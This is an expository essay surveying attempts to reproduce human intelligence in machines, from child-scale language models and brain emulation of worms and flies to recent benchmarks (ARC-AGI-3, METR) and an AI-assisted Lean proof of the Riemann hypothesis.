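Children hear fewer than 100 million words by their early teens, while developers train LLMs on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. In the BabyLM Challenge, held annually since 2023, researchers train language models on about as many words as a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives the limits as 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. The organisers want to find cheaper ways to train models and to learn something about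 how children acquire language.

A standard test in the challenge measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Guessing would give 50 per cent. The winner of the 2024 round, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, got about 86 per cent right after training on 100 million words, and about 81 per cent after 10 million. An individual person agrees with the official answers a little under 90 per cent of the time. A network with no grammar built in can evidently learn most of English grammar from as many words as a child encounters. The same model scored below 60 per cent on a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing would again give 50. Three-year-olds would presumably find many of those questions easy, because they have seen and handled the things the sentences describe.

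The latest full round of the BabyLM challenge, in 2025, ranked entries separately for language tasks and for likeness to human behaviour. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was trained to guess hidden words, and that the choice of hidden words changed during training. Competitors may go through their data up to ten times, and the rules do not limit computation. The challenge therefore tests how much a machine can learn from little data, but not whether it can do so with as little computation as a brain. For the fourth round, now under way, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese.

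Imitating children's circumstances more closely has helped surprisingly little. Many entrants in the first round presented easy material before hard, as parents might, and mostly gained nothing from it. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a finding that speech addressed to children does not consistently help models learn grammar in English, French or German. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that training on conversations, or with rewards modelled on child development, was not enough to produce a model that communicates well. Successful entries have mostly changed the network and the training method instead.

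*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) objects that a model with so little data depends mainly on its inductive bias, so its success is little evidence of how children learn unless that bias resembles a child's. This seems correct, and it limits what psychologists can conclude from BabyLM. Engineers can be more optimistic, because a suitable bias for grammar, which Guerzhoy said no proof had ruled out, turned out to be fairly easy to find.

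Most of a child's experience is not language, so text is an odd substitute for it. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Lake and two colleagues reported in *Science* on a model that learned from recordings of one child's experience. An Australian boy wore a head-mounted camera for about two sessions a week from the age of 6 to 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period, with some 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists similar when the frame and the utterance occurred together and dissimilar when they didn't.

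After training, the model was given a word such as "ball" and had to choose the matching picture out of four. It was correct about 62 per cent of the time on pictures from the boy's own recordings, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On photographs of unfamiliar objects against a white background, it was correct only about 35 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that a general learning method, with no built-in assumptions about what words refer to, can connect some words with things from a small sample of what one child saw and heard. Unlike a toddler, however, the model did not go on to use the words. It also received written transcripts of speech, whereas the boy had to pick out the words from a stream of sound.

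Some engineers now look to infants for ways to build better machines. Yann LeCun's programme, in which machines learn to predict the world from video, takes some of its inspiration from them. BabyVLM, by Shengao Wang and colleagues (2025), supplements the same boy's recordings with ordinary pictures whose captions are rewritten in the simple style adults use with small children. Models trained on the rewritten data did better on tests of infant-level skills than models trained on the recordings alone. This suggests that the recordings contain too little variety on their own for current methods. The boy had no rewritten captions, but he did have the 99 per cent of his days that went unrecorded, and he could handle objects.

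### Centaur

All these models start from an idea about how the mind works. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and many colleagues instead built Centaur from data on people's choices, and described it in *Nature* in July 2025. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices in tasks such as gambling on slot machines, remembering lists and sorting objects into categories. They wrote out every experiment as text, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an LLM with 70 billion weights, to predict each person's next choice.

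Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants left out of its training data, and it predicted their choices better than the specialised models psychologists had made for those tasks. It still predicted well when a familiar task about spaceships became one about flying carpets, when a gambling task offered three options instead of two, and when the task was logical reasoning, which its training had not covered. Training also made Centaur's internal activity more useful for predicting brain scans, although the training data included none.

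An early version of the Centaur paper described Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. Pirolli (2025) notes in *Not Even Wrong* that the published version made a weaker claim, but he rejects that claim too. He thinks Centaur leads away from a unified theory of the mind and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly disputes that matching people's behaviour means sharing their mental mechanisms.

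The critics also have direct evidence from a short-term memory test that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur. People can usually repeat about seven digits on this test, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. It predicts well in experiments like those it was trained on, but it evidently lacks the memory limit that shapes so much of human thinking. A model with the right mechanism would have that limit without needing examples of it.

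Centaur can predict people's choices without explaining them, like the tide tables in van Rooij and Guest's argument. Its success shows that those choices contain regularities that existing theories have missed, but not what the regularities are. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to find them. In one case study, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple theory did not, and used these to improve the theory until it predicted about as well as Centaur. This is a sensible way to use Centaur, with the simple theory providing the explanation.

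### What has a working model, and what does not

Psychologists have good working models of how memories fade and return with use, how people search for the solution to a well-defined puzzle, and how they choose between a few options with known rewards. EMPA, a computer model, learns the rules of a simple game about as fast as people do and behaves similarly while learning. Machines can also learn grammar and the names of some objects from roughly as much data as a child gets, but they may learn in a very different way.

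Nobody has a comparable model of how people handle exceptions to what they know. Cassimatis observes that a hill on a map means there is a hill in the landscape, unless builders have since levelled it or the map shows shifting sand dunes. Even a map of dunes can be right if satellites keep it up to date. No one could learn all these exceptions in advance, yet people recognise them almost instantly. LLMs now deal with many such exceptions in conversation, but not because their developers found out how people do it. Cassimatis also lists the problem of how the mind combines logic, memory and judgements of probability. The best models of these abilities use incompatible methods.

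The largest gap is where GPS failed. Ohlsson says that Newell and Simon's account of search is still central to understanding how people solve unfamiliar problems, but that it does not explain where the problem solver gets the set of possibilities to search. Suppose a chessboard has two diagonally opposite corners cut off, and someone tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. If they search through possible placements, they may go on almost forever. But the task is impossible, because each domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Psychologists know some hints that lead people to think of the colours, but they do not have a program that finds such a change of view for itself across the range of problems where people can, and this ability is a large part of natural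 general intelligence.

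## Attempts to copy the brain

Someone who doesn't know how people come up with new ideas could still try to copy the brain. Whole-brain emulation means reproducing a brain on a computer cell by cell, which might work even if nobody understood the result. Other researchers want to copy only the brain's general methods of learning. Both groups are trying to replicate intelligence by copying its mechanisms, but at such different levels of detail that an obstacle to one may not affect the other.

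### From tissue to program

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish an emulation from a simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

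Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal, often using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. After the animal dies, they harden the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and scan each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a job called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

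Next, researchers have to specify whether each cell excites or inhibits its neighbours, how strongly, and how fast it responds. Electron microscopes reveal few of the molecules that determine these properties, so researchers estimate the missing values from recordings or from similar cells. To test the model, they can compare its activity with recordings they did not use to build it, or connect it to a simulated body and check whether it behaves like the animal. Neither test is conclusive. Different settings of the neurons and synapses can produce much the same activity, so a model may match the animal and still have the wrong mechanism.

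### The worm

In 1986 John White and colleagues published the first map of a whole nervous system, that of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with roughly 300 neurons. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons on printed images with coloured pens. The project took 15 years. The map combined parts of five worms, and later studies found that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

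Four decades later, nobody has a program that does everything a worm does. OpenWorm, a community project begun in 2011, has built a simulated worm that can crawl, but in the version its developers described in 2018, the body sent no signals back to the neurons. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm includes this feedback. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does, using 136 simulated neurons and 96 muscles. But real worms also sleep, search for food in stages and learn which smells go with a meal.

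The main thing missing is data. BAAIWorm's developers could check their simulated cells against electrical recordings for only five representative neurons, and they set the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. The connectome also leaves out some of the ways neurons communicate. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also release molecules that act at a distance. The worm makes over 300 such molecules, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that accounts for them.

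Some researchers train artificial networks to predict the worm's neural activity without modelling the mechanism that produces it. In one such effort, networks trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict about 20 seconds ahead. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if accuracy keeps improving with data at the same rate.

The attempts to emulate the worm show that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to copy a brain. They are weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because nobody has yet recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once, and fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating any brain.

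### The fly

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Proofreading took 33 person-years. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model with surprisingly few additions. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs as a voltage that gradually leaks away, and it fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

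$$w_{ij} = W\, s_j\, n_{ij}$$

where n is the number of synapses between them on the map, and s is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. W is a single number for the entire brain, and it was the only one the team had to fit. They chose it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's proboscis fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

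The model's predictions matched 91 per cent of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. For example, it predicted which neurons a fly needs for these behaviours, and the team checked this by silencing the same neurons in real flies. This is impressive for a model with one fitted parameter. But feeding and grooming involve fairly direct routes from a sense organ to a muscle. The simulated neurons do not fire until stimulated, and the model does not include hunger or learning.

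In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest, describing the fly as a combination of Shiu's brain model, another group's model of the visual system and an existing simulated body.

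Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends taste and touch signals to the brain model and reads a few of its descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has more than a thousand of these. In the simulation, two types steer and another sets the speed, but the leg movements come from controllers already trained to imitate walking flies. Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The visual system also runs, but the company calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly influences what the simulated fly does.

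The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that almost any signal can look like fly behaviour once it has passed through a body that can already walk. Within two weeks, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, had demonstrated this. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, her team connected a simulated worm connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them, and the simulated fly walked.

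The Transmitter reports that Eon also used this kind of training to join its parts, but Eon describes hand-set connections and pre-trained controllers. On either account, the walking is not evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. The choice between feeding and grooming depended on the brain model, but Shiu's team had already shown those responses without a body. Shiu told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

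A better test would examine the activity inside the simulated brain. A real fly has a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns, like a compass needle. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether Eon's model has this, and how it controlled a body without a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Another useful check would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the simulated fly behaves any worse.

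### From fly to human

Nobody has mapped a whole mammal's brain. The largest detailed map so far, published by the MICrONS consortium in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The consortium first recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, so researchers can compare the activity of many of the cells with their connections. Most of the tracing still needs correction. By January 2025, people had proofread about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons.

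The step from a fly to a human depends on what one counts:

| | Fly | Mouse | Human | Human compared with fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion | 600,000 times |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | about 450 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ | 30 million times |
| Storage for images at 10 nm | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes | 25 to 35 million times |

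Going from the worm to the fly took 38 years and meant handling nearly 500 times as many neurons. Going from the fly to a human would mean repeating that increase a little more than twice. But the work of slicing and scanning depends on volume, and a human brain has 30 million times the volume of a fly's.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen sharply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. To map one for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. For a mouse brain, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. The proofreading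 estimate may already be too high, since newer software makes far fewer tracing errors.

Money may not solve the problem of recording neural activity. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can follow single cells only about 1 to 1.5 millimetres below the surface. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or 1 per cent of the brain, and take only two readings a second, too slow to catch individual spikes. Researchers who want to emulate a mouse or a person would therefore have to work out what most neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules. Nobody can yet do this reliably in any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning how in worms, flies and young fish, where people can measure both structure and activity.

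Computers are less of an obstacle, as the estimates of the brain's computation suggest. Simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons needs one or two terabytes of memory, and a human brain would need one or two thousand. Storing the data and moving it between chips is harder than doing the arithmetic.

The key findings published with the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggest that brains with under a million neurons could be faithfully emulated within a decade, for at most a few hundred million dollars. This seems plausible, given the fly connectome. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* goes further, calling human brain emulation a matter of "when, not if", though probably a few decades away. One of the institute's scientists helped write the emulation report. The forecast for human brains deserves much less confidence because it assumes that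 researchers will learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

### The Human Brain Project

The most expensive attempt so far began before most of these data existed. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project and promised it €1 billion. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade.

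The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without re-creating a human brain in a computer. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, it received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. (*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a review for the European Commission by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), describes the full €607 million as EU funding, but the project's own *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* says it includes contributions from partners.) In 2014 more than 150 scientists signed a letter protesting against the project's management and direction, and early the next year the project's board dissolved the three-person committee that Markram led.

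The project did produce useful things, including a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions, two computers modelled on the brain, and a shared platform for data and simulations called EBRAINS. Its researchers also built models of individual patients' brains, and a trial with 356 people is testing whether these help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. Pipa and colleagues judge the results impressive and say the project's specific objective was to build research infrastructure. But the project did not fulfil Markram's promise. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

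Markram's earlier Blue Brain Project suggests what a human version would have looked like. Its largest recent model contains 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex. The builders had no connectome, so they placed computer-generated neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the numbers matched those in real tissue. The simulated activity resembles a rat's in several ways, but the wiring was not copied from an actual rat. In 2013 the only complete connectome was the worm's, so a human simulation would have required even more guesswork. The human project's failure shows that its timetable was unrealistic, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if people had the data.

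### Borrowing the brain's methods

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects people to build AGI long before they can copy a brain. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that evolution produces designs that nobody can understand. For example, in 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary program to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit worked with only 37 logic gates, which seemed too few. It apparently relied on stray electrical effects between its parts, and it behaved differently on another chip of the same model. Neurons have many more side effects for evolution to use than logic gates do.

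Byrnes's best biological example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have had its connectome for decades and still cannot fully explain how it works, yet it only produces a rhythm, which Byrnes could program in one line of code. He concludes that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write their own code to do the same thing while ignoring most of the biological detail.

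Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, which he thinks applies one general learning method to nearly everything. He is less confident about the older parts of the brain that control instincts. An instinct might help in 500 situations and hurt in 499, with no simple reason for its exact form. He therefore claims that the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than a worm's nervous system. One reader objected that he used "understand" to mean knowing only the algorithms for humans but every molecular detail for the worm. Byrnes clarified that he was comparing an explanation of one identifiable set of human abilities with an explanation of the worm's entire design.

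With that clarification, the argument against waiting for a full account of the brain is convincing, but it gives less reason to think the remaining task is easy. The lobster's rhythm is simple to program because people already knew how to program rhythms. Nobody has a comparable method for programming a system that learns to invent new technology, and knowing that the neocortex does something useful does not provide one. Byrnes calls his expectation of AGI within a few decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists think understanding the brain will take centuries.

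### How different neurons are

Others doubt that the brain is a useful guide for AI at all. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains, despite the shared vocabulary. The units of an artificial network just pass numbers to one another, whereas most neurons in a mammal's brain send brief spikes whose timing can matter, and their branches process signals before passing them to the cell body. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed model of one neuron from a rat's cortex, and needed five to eight layers to do it.

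Artificial networks also learn differently from brains. In 1989 the biologist Francis Crick pointed out that backpropagation needs precise error signals to travel backwards through the network, and that real neurons have no obvious way to send them. A brain keeps changing its connections while it works, whereas most artificial networks stop changing their weights when training ends. Chemicals such as dopamine also alter how whole regions of the brain respond.

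These differences are a serious problem for anyone who wants to emulate a brain using simplified neurons, but they matter less to someone who only wants ideas from it. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognising network on what physiologists had found in the visual cortex of cats, and today's convolutional networks descend from it. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built the model of the fly's visual system that Eon reused. Its units are very simple and don't spike, but after the team gave them the fly's real wiring and trained the network to detect motion, many responded as the corresponding neurons do. The fly's visual system was a favourable case for such simple units, because many of its neurons don't spike either.

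Byrnes also replies that spikes may be part of the reason the brain learns well, or may only be what evolution had to work with. He doesn't think AGI needs to be as energy-efficient as the brain. He estimates that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. Engineers can therefore use the comparison with brains to find designs to try, but not to determine in advance which features of a neuron they can safely leave out.

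### If nobody can copy a brain

Even if every attempt at emulation fails, because nobody can record deep inside a living brain or because a brain depends on thousands of molecular details that no model can capture, it might still be possible to build a machine that does what a brain does. Thompson's evolved circuit was hard to copy because of its stray electrical effects, but an engineer could design an ordinary circuit to do the same job.

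Machines have already replicated small parts of what animals do without copying their brains. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks, flies and steers by sight. An artificial network trained on the movements of real flies controls it without using a fly connectome. Walking and flying are far from general intelligence, but researchers simulated them without first copying a fly's brain, just as engineers built working aeroplanes without first copying a bird.

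A failure would be more troubling if researchers built everything they thought relevant in a worm into a model, using measurements from the animal, and the model still could not learn or find food. They would first suspect a missing variable or an error. If they searched carefully and found neither, and the same thing happened with flies and mice, the results would begin to support Penrose's view that brains depend on something no computer can simulate. No emulation is yet complete enough for its failure to count as evidence for his view.

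However, one common reason for expecting AGI eventually is that engineers could always copy a brain if they ran out of other ideas. If attempts to copy the brain failed, that reason would be weaker, and engineers would have to find a design of their own.

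## Whether today's AI systems already reproduce it

Engineers built the most general AI systems so far by training neural networks to predict human writing and then training them further on tasks, not by rerunning evolution or copying a brain. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, says that human-level artificial intelligence already exists. Several researchers who helped develop the methods behind these systems disagree, and some of them doubt that language models will ever reach that level.

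### Prediction, then practice

Pre-training on human text gives an LLM wide knowledge but little ability to work out anything new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run his tests, reports that models with only this training still do badly on his 2019 puzzles.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a simple version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes several attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program checks each final answer. If r is the reward for an attempt, 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the training signal for attempt i is

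$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose four attempts out of sixteen are right. Each right attempt gets a signal of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more probable and the steps in the wrong ones less so. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. On questions from an American mathematics competition, the share that DeepSeek's model got right at the first attempt rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70. It also began to write longer chains of reasoning and to recheck its own work.

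If all sixteen attempts fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing. So this kind of training needs a reliable way to check the result and a model that already succeeds sometimes, which imitating human text provides. *ARC-AGI-3* describes similar limits for current systems. They can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and gets exact feedback on whether it is right. The foundation finds this strange because it thinks human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a field in the same way.

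### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is also the name of the foundation's newest test, a set of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only the basic knowledge Chollet attributes to all humans. They also tried to make the games differ from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

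Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. Scores depend on how many moves a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the machine takes a moves, its score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

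On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a machine that finishes every level in twice as many moves as the baseline would score only 25 per cent, so a low score can make a machine look further behind than it is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the games the foundation reserves for testing such models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists July scores of 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connected it to the games.

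ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two set-ups. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had found that the harness of July 2026 discarded this reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. Turning on the two memory features raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

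TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the models used different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in two months, which is still a very large rise. With the memory features on, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at its lowest reasoning setting.

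ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under the Standard harness. But the set-up with memory features seems fairer for judging what a whole machine can do. People playing a game remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and nobody regards their memory as outside help. The memory features also contain no advice about these games. With them, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games.

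Counting moves leaves out the money spent, however. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. By mid-November, ARC Prize's results listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at above 97 per cent. GPT-6.2 had the top score, 100 per cent, but Faisal (2026) says in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached this only with the Provider Adapter.

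Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours without being told about it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training a plausible cause of Opus 5's jump in score. Anthropic has not explained the jump. Practice on similar games would make the scores less impressive under Chollet's definition, though the hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

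### Longer tasks

The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It times skilled people on tasks that mostly involve software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. With t for the time a person needs, the curve has roughly the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5, released in 2025. A later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its tasks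 are that long.

A model with a 16-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for two days. If β is 1, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to four hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. The last figure is a large extrapolation, but it illustrates how demanding high reliability is. METR's tasks are also self-contained and mostly easy to score, whereas an employee's work depends on colleagues, earlier decisions and unwritten goals.

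### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

and which mathematicians extend to values of s where the sum has no finite value. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis says, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to any size stays very close to what a simple formula predicts.

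Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, and published no ordinary paper with it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, tests every step against basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

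A program can also prove something subtly different from what its author claims. Here, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already added the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, the year before.

| Who checked | What they confirmed |
|---|---|
| Lean and Mathlib communities, 21 November | The theorem matches Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof of it is correct |
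| Andrew Sutherland, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | All 175,187 files compile and pass the kernel, and the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Michael Rubinstein, University of Waterloo | The original code passes a repeat of these checks, and so does a later version of about 76,000 lines |

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the communities' statement, which the Mathlib Initiative and the non-profit that develops Lean endorsed. Two of the programs used to check the proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), dozens of people also recompiled the code without finding an error. The proof covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions,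 but not the still broader versions mathematicians have proposed.

Nobody has yet checked the proof the traditional way, by reading and understanding all of it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein's write-up for human readers is 265 pages long and incomplete. The shorter code came from Anthropic staff, again working with Claude. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC the rules date from before AI.

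The proof is therefore very unlikely to be wrong. It is less certain how much of it was Claude's work, because the only account comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. He says that he chose the approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that the work took about six weeks and that Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. If his account is roughly right, Claude supplied difficult mathematical ideas that no person had come up with in 167 years, which is hard to describe as repeating its training data.

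However, mathematics suits these systems unusually well because Lean gives a model exact feedback on whether each step is right. In thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky makes the same distinction, expecting the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He also notes that a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

### Roads, kitchens and memory

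Many ordinary activities have no such checker. LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, or 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. By 2021 Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 20 billion in simulation. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the teenager also has seventeen years of experience seeing and moving, but the gap is still enormous.

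By Waymo's own analysis of 127 million miles without a human driver, up to September 2025, its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on comparable roads. But when a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across San Francisco, many of the cars stopped in the road. Waymo said the cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from its staff, and too many requests had come in at once. Turing's example of a driver who sees red and green lights together describes this kind of situation. Waymo's cars also drive only in areas that the company has prepared for, and their skill is limited to driving.

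Household robots have further to go. In 2025 they had nothing like an ordinary adult's ability to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a meal. That year the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated π0.5, a robot controller that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in, though it often made mistakes. The company 1X also began taking orders for NEO, a household robot, and planned to have an employee steer it remotely through chores it could not do by itself. Robots are improving quickly, so these examples may soon be out of date.

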